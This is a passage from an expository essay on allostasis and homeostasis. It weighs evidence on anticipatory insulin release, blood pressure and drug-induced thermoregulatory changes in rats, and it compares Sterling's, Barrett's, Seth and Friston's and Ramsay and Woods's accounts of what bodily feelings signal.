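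An experiment could at least distinguish a fixed blood pressure target from a moving one. A researcher could lower a volunteer's pressure slightly with a short-acting drug, once while he was dozing at 80/50 and once while he was awake at 110/70. If 110/70 is a fixed target, his body should already be working to raise the pressure during the doze. If the doze has its own target, his body should resist the drug but return only to 80/50. To support Sterling's stronger claim, the researcher would also have to show that the target changes when the volunteer expects a new demand, before it arrives.

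If Sterling is wrong and a blood pressure of 110/70 is the body's target, hypertension is a fault in the sensors, the effectors or the target itself, and doctors are right to push the pressure back towards normal. On Sterling's account, the brain of someone with hypertension has learned to expect a need for high pressure. He suggests that this can start at school, where restless children have to sit still and obey, and notes that by the age of eighteen nearly half of American boys have an upper pressure of 130 or more. He doesn't compare them with similar boys who had no such schooling, so the link to school remains a conjecture.

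Sterling also argues from how the body responds to drugs for hypertension. A diuretic reduces blood volume, and the body compensates by tightening the vessels. If a second drug relaxes the vessels, the heart pumps harder. If a third drug restrains the heart, the patient can no longer exercise properly. These responses would show that something defends the high pressure, but not that it does so by prediction. A thermostat set to 25 °C also works against an open window, without forecasting anything. Large trials have found that drugs for high blood pressure reduce strokes, despite any compensation by the body.

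Sterling's reading would also affect what feelings could signal. If he is right, a blood pressure of 170/90 during sex suits what the man is doing, like the skier's racing heart, so it is not surprising that pleasure accompanies it. In *What Is Health?*, Sterling defines health as the capacity for adaptive variation and disease as the shrinking of that capacity. By this standard, a person whose blood pressure no longer falls during sleep is ill because the pressure has stopped varying.

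### Insulin before a meal

Sterling's other main example is insulin, the hormone that makes muscle and fat take up glucose and makes the liver stop releasing it. According to Sterling, when a person sits down to eat, the sight, smell and taste of food trigger insulin release through the nerves well before glucose from the meal reaches the blood. This early pulse can prevent a large rise in blood glucose. Textbooks usually present insulin as a case of feedback instead, in which the pancreas detects the rise after a meal and releases insulin, which returns glucose to about 90 milligrams per decilitre. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, have to predict the rise themselves and inject insulin before they eat.

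Physiologists call the early pulse the cephalic phase of insulin release because it starts with signals from the head. To look for it, they show people food, let them eat it, or ask them to chew it and spit it out, and take blood every few minutes. Human studies up to 2019 tested 119 such conditions. Insulin rose by at least 1 microunit per millilitre within ten minutes in 41 per cent of them, and the rise was statistically significant in 22 per cent. Where insulin rose, the median increase was 2.5 microunits per millilitre, about 30 per cent above the starting level.

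That is a small change. An early rise of 2.5 microunits would be about 1 per cent of the insulin a person releases in response to a mixed meal. Insulin also rises and falls spontaneously every 5 to 17 minutes, by 1 to 17 microunits, so some of the apparent responses may be ordinary pulses that happened to follow the food. Five studies in this group also measured blood glucose, and only one found that it fell along with the early release.

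The early insulin response may depend on the food. Teff, Devine and Engelman, in *Sweet taste* (1995), found that men's insulin rose when they chewed apple pie and spat it out, but not when they rinsed their mouths with solutions of sugar, aspartame or saccharin. The response may also depend on the person. Lasschuijt, Mars and colleagues (2018), in *Exacting Responses*, had 18 men chew strawberry gels that differed in hardness and sweetness, and found no early response overall. They classed 54 per cent of the insulin curves as responsive, and within that group insulin was slightly higher at some moments with harder and sweeter gels. But the curves for two other hormones didn't confirm this classification. If some of the "responsive" curves were spontaneous pulses, the differences within the group would be hard to interpret.

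The sharpest disagreement concerns an experiment in which volunteers chewed food while an infusion held their blood glucose at 6 millimoles per litre, slightly above its usual fasting level. Chewing roughly tripled their pancreatic polypeptide, a hormone that indicates activity in the vagus nerve, so the signal from the brain had apparently reached the pancreas. Their insulin didn't change, and the investigators concluded that people lack the insulin response. Eliasson and colleagues (2017), in *Cephalic phase of insulin secretion in response to a meal is unrelated to family history of type 2 diabetes*, object that the raised glucose made this experiment quite different from the same group's earlier work, which had found the response. But the investigators had chosen that level to imitate the start of a meal and make a response more likely, so the objection doesn't explain why insulin didn't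 change.

The early pulse may also be the wrong thing to measure. Strictly defined, it includes only insulin that the pancreas releases before blood glucose begins to rise, but signals from the mouth might also strengthen the much larger release that follows. Ahrén and Holst (2001) gave women trimethaphan, a drug that blocks nerve signals to the internal organs, and found that their blood glucose rose higher after a meal. This suggests that the nerves help to control glucose, although the drug also blocks nerves to the stomach and intestines and could have changed how quickly food reached the intestines.

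Pullicin, Glendinning and Lim (2021), in *Cephalic phase insulin release*, call the literature on this early insulin release controversial, partly because of contradictory findings. *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating* still describes early insulin as helping to keep blood glucose steady during a meal. The human evidence is consistent with a small response in some people to some foods. It doesn't support Sterling's suggestion that the early pulse can prevent a large rise in glucose, at least as a general description of what happens at meals.

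The case is stronger in rodents, but experiments on mice also raise the question of what should count as a prediction. Mice release insulin early in response to the flavour of a chow only if they have eaten that chow before, which looks like a learned prediction. But glucose in the mouth can also trigger the release through the proteins that carry it into cells there, according to *Sugar signals from oral glucose transporters elicit cephalic-phase insulin release in mice*. This looks more like a reflex. *The cephalic phase of insulin release is modulated by IL-1β* traces part of the mechanism to microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, which release an immune signal that activates the vagus nerve.

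Sterling can count both as predictions, because he thinks natural selection builds prior knowledge into sensors. Sugar in the mouth has nearly always been followed by sugar in the blood, and a mouse that inherits the reflex benefits from that regularity without learning it. But on this definition many simple reflexes are predictions, and we no longer learn much about what the brain is doing by contrasting prediction with feedback. For example, when food arrives in the gut, cells in its lining release hormones that increase insulin before most of the glucose has been absorbed. This doesn't require a forecast from the brain, so anticipation in the control of insulin is not by itself evidence for the central forecaster in Sterling's argument.

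## The view that feelings report expected demand

The brain could regulate the body by forecasting even if feelings tracked only the body's present state. Anyone who thinks that feelings signal expected demand therefore has to add something to Sterling's theory, and writers have done so in different ways.

### Nausea and dizziness as lessons

Sterling himself adds little. In the Schulkin volume he returns to conflicts between organs, as when the woman runs for a train after a large lunch. He writes that the brain produces the nausea or dizziness, and that people remember these sensations vividly and so are less likely to repeat the situation. He thinks one such experience can permanently add to the prior knowledge the brain uses to predict.

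This makes unpleasant feelings useful for later forecasts, but it doesn't make them forecasts. The woman's nausea concerns a conflict she already has, and it helps her only next time, when she eats less or leaves earlier. Damasio and Carvalho also think that feelings help people learn what causes imbalances, so Sterling's remark fits the present-condition view at least as well. Dizziness could equally report a present shortage, since the blood supply to the brain has usually fallen by the time a person feels dizzy, though it might seem more like a warning because sitting down right away may prevent fainting.

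### How Barrett gets from regulation to affect

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, takes this view much further. *Interoceptive Predictions in the Brain* (Barrett and Simmons, 2015) proposed a mechanism for interoceptive prediction, and *The theory of constructed emotion* (Barrett, 2016) made such prediction the basis of a general theory of emotion.

The mechanism starts in regions of the cortex that control the internal organs, including the front of the insula. These regions use past experience to estimate how the body's resources compare with what it will soon need. They then send commands through the brainstem and spinal cord to adjust the heart, hormones and immune system for what the brain expects a moment later. Barrett's notes to *How Emotions Are Made* give the example of standing up. Before a person stands, the heart beats faster and harder and the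 blood vessels tighten, so that blood still reaches the brain once the person is upright.

When the control regions issue these commands, they also send a copy to the middle and back of the insula, where it sets up a pattern of activity that represents the sensations the commands should produce. The insula also receives signals from the body and computes the difference between the expected and actual sensations. This prediction error travels back to the control regions, which can issue new commands, revise the expected sensations or turn down the incoming signals. In Northeastern University's *Rigorous science upends the mind-body myth*, Barrett describes a single system that regulates the body and also "manufactures the sensations in the body that result from that regulation".

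Barrett and Simmons think that a person's experience of her body consists mostly of the sensations her brain expects, with the body's actual state keeping those expectations in check. The control regions have few of the cells that compute and pass on errors, so they should revise their predictions more slowly than the body changes. The signals from the organs are also noisy, and many travel along fibres without myelin. Singer and Damasio take the lack of myelin as a sign that interoception follows the body in real time, whereas Barrett and Simmons mention it in explaining why the brain may give the signals less weight. The lack of myelin alone doesn't establish which view is right.

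None of this yet explains why anything feels good or bad. Barrett calls that side of experience affect, which combines valence and arousal. *Social regulation of allostasis* (Atzil and Barrett, 2017) describes affect as the low-dimensional features of interoception, meaning that the brain reduces many bodily signals to a few general qualities. *The neurobiology of interoception and affect* (Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist, 2024) likewise compares the process to data compression. Someone who wakes up feeling rotten may be short of sleep, dehydrated or coming down with a cold, and the feeling could be the same in all three cases.

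### The added premises

Barrett and Simmons claim that the brain predicts sensations as well as needs, which Sterling's theory doesn't imply. They infer this partly from an account of movement by Friston and colleagues, in which the motor cortex sends sensory regions a copy of what a movement should feel like. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. The motor cortex does receive corrective signals, and in macaques it has a cell layer that the account supposed was missing.

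Barrett also connects allostasis to active inference. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* (2026) finds a deep correspondence between the two but warns that anyone claiming they are formally identical would have to specify the brain's model, its prediction errors and the confidence it gives them. *Applying the Theory of Constructed Emotion to Police Decision Making* also goes beyond Sterling's argument that preparing for needs is more efficient than reacting to them, theorizing that all mental events, including thoughts and emotions, are predictive and subject to the constraints of allostasis.

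The link between bodily signals and affect is a further assumption. Barrett and Simmons write only that pleasure, displeasure and arousal are "thought to be rooted in interoception".

The expected-demand view depends most on the premise that affect reflects future demands. In Barrett's mechanism, the brain estimates the balance between the body's resources and its coming needs, and it also predicts the sensations that its commands will produce. If affect summarizes only those sensations, a coming demand can influence it only through the body's preparations, such as a faster heartbeat. That would be close to Damasio's account of fear, except that the brain's best guess about the body would replace a map of it. Affect signals how well the body can meet coming demands only if it also summarizes the balance between resources and needs.

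Barrett's papers aren't consistent about this. Barrett and Simmons define allostasis in their glossary as activating bodily systems to return the body to homeostasis. Atzil and Barrett write of the "unpleasantness of allostasis deviation" and the pleasantness of regaining allostasis. A defender of the present-condition view could accept Atzil and Barrett's wording almost as it stands, although they expect the range from which the body deviates to change with circumstances.

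### The body budget

Barrett calls allostasis "body budgeting" when writing for general readers, as in her New York Times essay *Your Brain Is Not for Thinking*. In the passages Bownds (2020) reproduced on his blog, the budget tracks resources such as water, salt and glucose. Standing up, running and learning are withdrawals, and eating and sleeping are deposits. The metaphor illustrates why a day of difficult study might affect someone's mood, and why rest or a meal might improve it.

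The budget metaphor also leaves out some features of regulation. Money is a single currency, but the body can't substitute glucose for water. Solms makes this point with an animal in a burning building, which goes on suffocating however much it cools. Blood glucose can also be too high, which is rarely true of a bank balance. And a budget records totals, while much of regulation is getting supplies to the right place in time. A person who faints on standing up has enough blood, but too little of it is in her head.

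The image is also ambiguous, because "budget" can mean a balance or a plan. Someone with plenty of money in the bank may worry about next month's bills, and someone with almost none may be cheerful because she gets paid tomorrow. The present-condition view is right if feelings follow the balance, and the expected-demand view is right if they follow the plan. This ambiguity may be why the image seems to support more than the mechanism does.

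### Feeling as inference and control

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, treats feelings as a kind of perception. When a person sees a face, her brain has inferred the most likely cause of the light reaching her eyes. Her brain must also infer the state of her heart, gut and blood from ambiguous signals, and Seth thinks emotional feelings are the content of that inference.

The brain infers the body's state mainly to control it. A person may turn over an unfamiliar object to find out what it is, but she would gain nothing from raising her blood pressure to a dangerous level to see whether it came down again. Seth and Friston therefore think the brain's model of the body serves regulation more than accurate description, though the model has to be good enough to regulate with.

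Seth and Friston also argue that the bodily change and the feeling arise in a circle, with neither coming first. Predictions about the body drive its reflexes, and signals from the body then revise the predictions. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James had instead argued that the bodily change comes first, so that we are afraid because we tremble. One of Seth and Friston's examples is blushing. Suppose a guest realizes she has called her host by the wrong name. Her brain predicts the warm face that goes with embarrassment, and her reflexes widen the blood vessels in her cheeks to match. The warmth she then senses confirms the prediction, which may make her blush more. An experimenter could still intervene at one point in the circle, for example by warming her cheeks, but neither the flush nor the embarrassment causes the whole episode.

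In theories of perception like Seth's, a prediction is the brain's guess about the signals it is receiving, which may concern only the present. A feeling made up of such guesses would estimate the body's current condition, which the present-condition view could accommodate. The account involves the future when predictions act as set points for a coming demand, as when heart rate rises before a sprint. Seth and Friston's treatment of low blood sugar also involves the future. The brain can let reflexes release stored glucose, or it can turn down the signals that drive those reflexes while the person prepares a meal, depending on how confident it is in its expectations about what the person will do.

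Seth and Friston don't claim that every such prediction is conscious, and they leave open what makes some of them conscious. But researchers could test whether feelings follow predictions, as Seth and Friston hold, or prediction errors, as Solms holds.

### Demand, cost and confidence

"Expected demand" can mean at least three things. A feeling might report what the brain expects the coming situation to require of the body, how much it expects the effort to deplete the person, or how confident it is that the body can meet the demand.

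Suppose a walker has 100 units of energy to spare and expects the climb ahead to take 60. If she has a fever, the same climb might take 80, so the expected cost rises even though the hill hasn't changed. Her confidence in the estimate can also change even if the estimate doesn't. If her errors follow a bell curve and her estimate of 60 has a standard deviation of 10, she is almost certain to reach the top. If the standard deviation is 40, perhaps because she has no map, she has about a one in six chance of running out of energy on the way.

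Sterling holds that blood pressure and blood glucose follow expected demand, but he doesn't say that feelings do. Barrett comes closer to saying this about emotions. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026), she regards categories such as fear and anger as something like predictive "action plans", and a plan for running from a dog has to include some estimate of what running will require. On her account, affect is closer to a report of expected cost, because her notes describe allostasis as preparing the body according to costs and benefits.

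Some researchers think feelings report how confident the brain is that it can meet the body's needs. Seth and Friston describe a proposal that fatigue and depression involve beliefs about the brain's capacity to regulate the body, or "allostatic self-efficacy". Solms partly agrees, since he thinks an animal feels a need when it is uncertain of meeting it. Seth and Friston don't choose among demand, cost and confidence in their own theory.

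Expected demand can't determine valence by itself. A skier at the top of a slope and a hiker in front of a bear may both expect to exert themselves hard, but the skier is enjoying it. Expected strain on the body can't determine valence either, because people pay to run marathons. Confidence explains more, since the skier trusts herself to get down and the hiker isn't sure of getting away from the bear. But confidence isn't enough, because someone can be sure of getting through a dull afternoon and still not enjoy it. Perhaps demand explains more about arousal, and confidence more about valence. Feldman and colleagues speculate that valence and arousal arise from different processes, though they look for these in the nerve pathways from the body.

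### Unease before an exam

An hour before an exam, a student's heart pounds and her stomach tightens. Sterling's theory suggests that her body is responding to a prediction, though she may conclude that something is wrong with her. *Adaptive signal theory* (2026) similarly describes heightened arousal and a strong cortisol response as calibrated preparation. On this reading, her unease is a sign that her body is getting ready.

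A student whose heart pounds before an exam can accept that the feeling reports expected demand without concluding that her body has prepared correctly. The Harvard footballers' preparation wasted glucose, and she will need less fuel than they did because she will be sitting down. The monkeys in Mason's experiments released the same kind of hormones when they only had to pay attention, so some mobilization before mental effort seems normal, but the experiments don't show how much of it helps. This reading also doesn't rule out illness. A pounding heart can come from a rhythm disorder, and preparation that goes on for months can cause the damage that McEwen and Stellar called allostatic load.

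What she should do depends on what the unease reports. If it reports demand, she learns only that the exam will be hard, which she probably knew. If it reports cost, she may be short of sleep or food, and breakfast would help. If it reports a lack of confidence, she might do better to work through a past paper. She can't tell which from the feeling alone, and Barrett herself warns that people's experience is rarely a guide to the inner workings of their brains. Even if she eats breakfast and the unease lifts, the meal may only have taken her mind off the exam.

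Her unease isn't a malfunction on the present-condition view either. Damasio would say she is feeling changes that have taken place in her heart and stomach, and he can agree that they prepare her for the exam. The expected-demand view further predicts that her unease should lessen if she learns the exam has been postponed, even before her heart slows down.

### Why a feeling is about something

People are afraid of a particular dog, angry with a particular brother-in-law and homesick for one town. A summary of how regulation is going might explain why these states are unpleasant and how agitated they are, but it doesn't specify what they are about. Rolls (2025) raises a related objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He accepts that the body regulates itself by prediction where that is useful, but he objects that Barrett doesn't base her theory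 on rewards and punishers. He holds that emotions are states that rewarding or punishing stimuli produce, and that these states give an animal its goals. On this theory a feeling can have an object from the beginning, because a particular thing caused it.

Barrett's reply is that affect alone isn't about anything. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, an emotion also needs information from outside the body and learned concepts. In Quanta Magazine's example, a racing heart, fast breathing and tense muscles count as fear when a dog is chasing the person. *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) compares this process to detective work, in which affect registers a disturbance and categorization infers its most plausible cause. If that is right, people should sometimes get the cause wrong. The student might blame the exam for unease that comes from too much coffee. The reply is reasonable,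 but it means that Barrett's theory of concepts explains what emotions are about, and allostasis explains only their tone.

Seth and Friston avoid the two stages. In their theory, one model predicts both what the person will see and hear and what she will sense inside her body, so seeing the dog already shapes her predictions about her heart. Fear of the dog is then a single state from the start. This gives the feeling a context, but it leaves unclear why she fears the dog and not the fence she also sees behind it.

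Learning may help with that. Atzil and Barrett suggest that an infant learns to associate relief from hunger or cold with the person who provides it, so her concept of her caretaker includes the unpleasantness of the need and the pleasantness of the relief. By the same reasoning, the fence would have no history of bringing anything good or bad. But relief from hunger is a reward by most definitions, so Rolls could object that this explanation depends on the rewards he accuses Barrett of leaving out.

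The objection also has less force against some versions of the expected-demand view. A forecast of demand is normally about something, such as having to outrun the dog, but general confidence in one's ability to cope needn't be about anything in particular. That may help explain low moods and fatigue, which often don't seem to be about anything. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the anatomy of the interoceptive pathways makes affective states hard to locate in time and space.

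Thirst is harder to explain as a low-detail summary, because a thirsty person knows to drink and not to eat. Feldman and colleagues count hunger and thirst among the distinct mental states that share the qualities of valence and arousal. If so, she must learn what she needs from more detailed signals, such as a dry mouth, and the summary accounts only for how bad it feels to go without.

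## The view that allostasis adds nothing to homeostasis

Barrett and Simmons define allostasis as returning the body to homeostasis, so the two hardly sound like rivals. Some physiologists think the newer word was never needed. According to Ramsay and Woods, Roger Carpenter argued in 2004 that allostasis is a vague cluster of ideas that had always belonged to homeostasis. He blames the confusion on teaching that presented negative feedback as the body's only kind of control, a "folk-belief" that eventually reached the universities.

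According to Bechtel and Bich, Carpenter counts several kinds of control as homeostatic. Besides ordinary negative feedback, these include feedback that adjusts the controller's own settings and feedback that uses a copy of the controller's commands. In the heated room, a controller that adjusts its settings would respond more strongly to each degree of error after several nights on which the temperature sank too far. One that uses a copy of its commands would keep a record of the heat on its way, so it wouldn't turn on more heat during the hour's delay. Even without a weather forecast, this second controller acts on an estimate of how warm the room is about to be, so if it is homeostatic, some anticipation is homeostatic too.

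### What Bernard and Cannon wrote

Carpenter has good grounds for saying that homeostasis never required a fixed set point. Bernard wrote of the *fixité* of the internal environment, which translators often render as constancy, though Ramsay and Woods think he meant stability. He also wrote of the "relative constancy" of water and said the body keeps oxygen "more or less constant". Cannon chose "homeo", meaning similar, over "homo", meaning the same, to allow for some variation. In his account of blood sugar, nothing has to compare the level with a target. When sugar rises above its usual range, some of it floods into the loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and it flows back when the level in the blood drops.

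Bechtel and Bich trace the fixed target to the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, and physiologists took up the idea. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) dates the change in how physiologists described homeostasis to the 1960s. By 1982 a leading textbook by Arthur Guyton defined homeostasis as the maintenance of "static, or constant, conditions". Sterling and Eyer were therefore right about the textbooks of their time, although Cannon had never held the view they attacked.

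The history supports Carpenter less on anticipation. Ramsay and Woods find neither learning nor anticipation in Cannon's descriptions of homeostasis. This is odd, because Cannon had seen anticipation in Harvard footballers, whose blood glucose rose before a game, and in 1945 he discussed Pavlov's work on digestive juices that flow before an animal eats. He left such cases out of his definition of homeostasis.

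Other physiologists had published the two main claims of allostasis, that targets move and that the body anticipates, under the name homeostasis before Sterling and Eyer proposed the new term in 1988. Hammel and his colleagues described an adjustable set point in 1963, and Moore-Ede divided homeostasis into a reactive and a predictive kind in 1986.

Ramsay and Woods think a learned response that prevents a disturbance fits Cannon's idea of homeostasis well enough, since it does the same corrective work sooner. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge disagrees, because no departure in the regulated variable has triggered the response. His rule is clear, but it puts responses that do the same job into different categories. If blood vessels narrow because the skin is cold while the body's core is still warm, the response isn't homeostatic on his rule, though the same narrowing would be if a drop in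 core temperature had caused it.

### Blood glucose before a meal

Blood glucose can fall shortly before an animal eats. Research going back to the nutritionist Jean Mayer in the 1950s treats the fall as a deficit that triggers eating to correct it. Ramsay and Woods point out that the fall could equally be preparation. The animal expects food and releases insulin, which lowers its glucose beforehand so that it doesn't rise as high after the meal. Blood samples would look the same in either case. A researcher who assumes that regulation means negative feedback may never consider the second explanation.

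Ramsay and Woods have some evidence that animals don't usually eat in response to a deficit. They describe experiments by the psychologist George Collier, whose rats changed the timing, size and number of their meals to suit his constraints and still kept a stable body weight. *Physiological Regulation* (2016) adds that animals release insulin at the time of day when food usually arrives, even if none comes. Rats can learn to release it in response to an odour within two trials, whereas Pavlov often needed more than a hundred to make dogs salivate to a sound. Ramsay and Woods attribute the difference to relevance, since food outside a laboratory comes with smells but not with the sound of a metronome.

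They also claim, as Sterling does, that the early insulin can greatly limit the rise in glucose, but the human studies don't support this. The preparatory explanation of the fall therefore has weaker support in people than in rodents.

Both explanations can also be true of the same meal. Ramsay and Woods note that if a signal for food leads an animal to release insulin and no food follows, its glucose can drop too low. The animal released the insulin in preparation for a meal, but the resulting shortage might then make it look for food through negative feedback.

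### Cost and vagueness

Day's 2005 question about homeostatic load is also an argument for the older concept, homeostasis. If allostasis means regulation that burdens the body, then all regulation is allostasis. Ramsay and Woods accept that both kinds of regulation burden the body, but they think homeostasis keeps the burden low by coordinating its responses.

Michel Cabanac, a physiologist who worked on body temperature, argued in 2006 that the word "allostasis" blurs the understanding of regulation. The definitions that Ramsay and Woods collect give him some support, because they differ. Peters and McEwen (2012) define allostasis as an active process by which organisms adapt to threats "in order to maintain homeostasis". The addiction researcher George Koob (2010) defines an allostatic state as a chronic deviation from the normal operating level. A healthy woman's morning rise in blood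 pressure is allostasis by Sterling and Eyer's definition but not an allostatic state by Koob's.

Cabanac's complaint about loose use applies to homeostasis as well. Researchers have used "homeostasis" for the amount of transmitter in a nerve ending and for how far people live up to their personal values. If loose use were a reason to drop a term, physiologists would have to drop both homeostasis and allostasis.

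### Effectors that cooperate and effectors that compete

Ramsay and Woods want to keep the word allostasis but narrow its meaning, basing it on what the effectors are doing instead of on the level of the regulated variable. They start from a 1973 experiment in which Carlisle and Ingram warmed pigs' spinal cords while cooling the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, or did the reverse. The pigs showed warming and cooling responses at the same time. Evelyn Satinoff concluded in 1978 that no single controller runs all these responses. Each sensor-effector pair forms a loop with its own threshold, and body temperature settles wherever the loops balance.

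Suppose it is 10 °C outside, and a room's thermostat-controlled heater uses 900 watts to keep the room at 19 °C. Someone then installs an air conditioner with its own thermostat, and the air conditioner removes 900 watts for each degree above 18 °C. The room settles at about 18.5 °C, which is neither device's target. The heater now uses about 1,330 watts, and the air conditioner removes about 470 of them. The thermometer reading has dropped by only half a degree, but the heater is using nearly 50% more power.

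Ramsay and Woods say that the level of a variable can't distinguish homeostasis from allostasis. They reserve "homeostasis" for effectors that work together and stop when they are no longer needed, and they include learned anticipation in it. They use "allostasis" for disordered regulation, which covers responses that overcorrect a disturbance while it is still present, responses that continue after it has gone, and effectors that compete in circumstances for which evolution hasn't prepared the animal.

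Their proposal also weakens Sterling's argument that efficient regulation needs a central controller. Independent loops can look coordinated because each responds to a temperature the others helped produce. But most of the evidence comes from body temperature. When muscle and gut need the same blood, a shared temperature can't determine which gets it, so Sterling's case for a controller in the brain may be stronger.

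### Armadillos, fentanyl and laughing gas

A study of armadillos that Kjell Johansen published in 1961 puzzled Hammel, who had written the thermostat equation for body heat. In air at −5 °C the animals shivered until their body temperature was as much as 3 °C higher than in mild conditions. Hammel and a colleague later found that the extra heat lasted throughout a three-hour exposure. Under Hammel's equation, shivering should have stopped once the error was gone. Ramsay and Woods suggest that cold sensors near the skin kept the shivering going. If so, the shivering would be an inherited response to a sign of coming heat loss, and a defender of homeostasis could call it anticipation that is too strong.

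A drug's effect on pain can reverse in a similar way. Ramsay and Woods describe a 2002 experiment in which 14 rats carried pumps that released the opioid fentanyl at a steady rate, while 13 others received salt water. The researchers pressed on each rat's paw until the rat cried out. At first the drug raised the pressure the rats could bear. Later they could bear less than the untreated rats, although the pumps were still running, so withdrawal can't explain the change.

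The most detailed experiments used nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. In *Repeated nitrous oxide exposure in rats causes a thermoregulatory sign-reversal*, Ramsay, Woods and Kaiyala (2014) gave 16 rats a mixture containing 60 per cent nitrous oxide in twelve three-hour sessions over 26 days. The rats lived in an alleyway that was about 8 °C at one end and 38 °C at the other, so they could choose how warm to be. In the first three sessions the gas lowered their body temperature. In the fourth to sixth it no longer did, and from the seventh their temperature rose above normal early in the session.

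In every session, the rats spent the first 90 minutes in places 5 to 7 °C cooler than the ones they chose when breathing ordinary air. A final test in a chamber that measures heat showed that the late overheating came mainly from extra heat production, so the rats were producing extra heat and seeking cooler places at the same time.

Kaiyala and Ramsay (2018), in *Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations to serial administrations*, repeated the procedure with 72 rats, twelve at each of six concentrations from 0 to 75 per cent. This time the twelve sessions took place in small chambers at about 22 °C. Body temperature early in the session was higher in the last session than in the first, by 0.75 °C at 45 per cent, 1.47 °C at 60 per cent and 2.18 °C at 75 per cent. The rats then had one session in the alleyway. Those breathing 30 per cent or more chose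 cooler places but still warmed up. The alleyway offered temperatures as low as 8 °C, but the two groups breathing the most gas chose about 20 or 21 °C on average.

The gas also made the rats run about. Each metre they covered was associated with a temperature rise of about 0.03 °C, and once Kaiyala and Ramsay allowed for distance, the concentration of the gas no longer had a statistically significant effect on temperature. Some of the heat in the alleyway may therefore have come from exercise. But the rats had also warmed up in the small chambers, where they had little room to run.

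It is also unclear why the rats preferred the cold. They chose cooler places in the first session, when the gas had already made them colder than normal, so the preference can't have started as a way to correct overheating. The gas may have lowered the temperature they were defending, or acted on the preference directly. Kaiyala and Ramsay also describe an earlier experiment in which rats developed the overheating in an alleyway held at 21 °C. When the experimenters turned on the temperature gradient, the rats moved to cooler places and kept their temperature normal. That looks like ordinary homeostasis, with behaviour correcting an error caused by another effector.

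It is unknown whether any of this happens in people. *Nitrous oxide consistently attenuates thermogenic and thermoperceptual responses to repetitive cold stress* (2023) tested healthy volunteers who breathed 30 per cent nitrous oxide several times within about ten hours. The gas weakened their defences against cold each time, and they showed no sign of adapting. But the rats changed only after several sessions spread over days, so the human experiment may have been too short.

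The proposal has the drawback of using "allostasis" for nearly the opposite of what Sterling and Eyer meant, since it classes the healthy anticipation that interested them as homeostasis. Measuring effectors also isn't enough to apply the proposal. Ramsay and Woods mention evidence that an animal's body clock and its behaviour pull its temperature in opposite directions every day, but they don't count this as allostasis because such animals evolved that way. A researcher who finds two effectors in competition therefore still has to judge whether evolution prepared the animal for the situation.

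### Replacing homeostasis or adding to it

In 2004, Sterling argued that allostasis should replace homeostasis because homeostasis relies on reacting after the event and assumes a fixed set point. Neither objection applies to a version of homeostasis that includes anticipation and changing set points.

His claim about the goal of regulation is harder to fit within homeostasis, since he thinks the body varies to perform efficiently, not to stay constant. Bechtel and Bich reply that Bernard and Cannon were also concerned with performance. On their reading, the organism maintains the conditions in which it can carry on the activities that keep it alive. Their test case is fever, where a rise of 1 or 2 °C to fight an infection serves that end but a rise of 4 or 5 °C doesn't.

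A definition of homeostasis that includes allostasis is a good one, but it is too broad to predict how the body will regulate itself. It fits a runner whose blood pressure rises before she moves and one whose blood pressure rises afterwards, provided that both get enough oxygen. According to Sterling's theory, the rise should often come first. So even if allostasis is only a kind of homeostasis, the claim that the brain regulates the body mostly by prediction still has to be tested.

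In 2012, Michael Power and Jay Schulkin took a middle position, describing allostasis and homeostasis as compatible and complementary parts of regulation. An animal fattening up for hibernation could illustrate this, since it defends a higher level of fat while its blood oxygen stays within the usual range. One could say that allostasis changes some variables so that homeostasis can protect others. But some variables, such as blood pressure, could go on either side, because reflexes steady it and it also has to change to keep the tissues supplied with oxygen.

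### What this leaves for feelings

If homeostasis can include anticipation, calling a feeling homeostatic doesn't determine what it signals. The present-condition and expected-demand views differ on which quantity a feeling follows. It could be the level of a regulated variable, the gap between that level and the one the body defends, the activity of the effectors, or a forecast.

In the temperature experiments, rats breathing nitrous oxide for the first time were colder than normal and moved to cooler places, so a simple comparison of core temperature with its normal level did not guide their choice. Volunteers who breathed the gas in the cold lost heat faster but felt the cold less. But the drug dulls perception, so these results are a poor guide to what feelings normally track, and the rats couldn't report what they felt.

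Independent loops are also a problem for the idea that a feeling signals a departure from balance. Someone with cold skin and a warm core may be too cold by one loop's threshold and too hot by another's. Solms's equation takes one prediction error for each variable, but here there seem to be two, with opposite signs. The account would need a rule for which error the person feels, or for how the two combine.

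The fall in blood glucose before lunch would make a cleaner test. An experimenter could use an infusion to keep a volunteer's glucose steady through the late morning, without telling him, and ask him every few minutes how hungry he is. If he still gets hungry at his usual time, his hunger doesn't depend on the fall. If he doesn't, the fall contributes to his hunger, even if his body was lowering its glucose to prepare for lunch.

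## What each view predicts, worked through for thirst

If the volunteer still gets hungry before lunch with his glucose held steady, his hunger might track a forecast of need, a recent change in that forecast, or some other bodily signal. An example with invented numbers can show how these possibilities differ, and thirst suits this because a drink takes time to reach the blood.

Suppose a woman's blood is 6 units more concentrated than its preferred value. She drinks a glass of water in less than two minutes, but none of it reaches her blood until minute 10. The water then lowers the concentration by 0.2 units a minute until minute 40, when it is back at its preferred value. For simplicity, she loses no water in the meantime.

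Her thirst might follow one of four quantities. The present deviation is the distance between her blood's current concentration and its preferred value. The speed of improvement is how fast that distance is shrinking. The forecast deviation is the distance her brain expects at a later time, here minute 40. The change in the forecast is how much that expectation has just risen or fallen.

| Minute | Present deviation | Speed of improvement (units per minute) | Forecast deviation at minute 40 if she drinks nothing more | Change in that forecast over the last two minutes |
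|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before drinking) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | down 6 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.2, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

If thirst follows the present deviation of the blood, she should be as thirsty at minute 2 as she was before she drank, and half as thirsty at minute 25. If it follows the forecast deviation, her thirst should be gone by minute 2. Most people feel relief early, which fits the forecast better.

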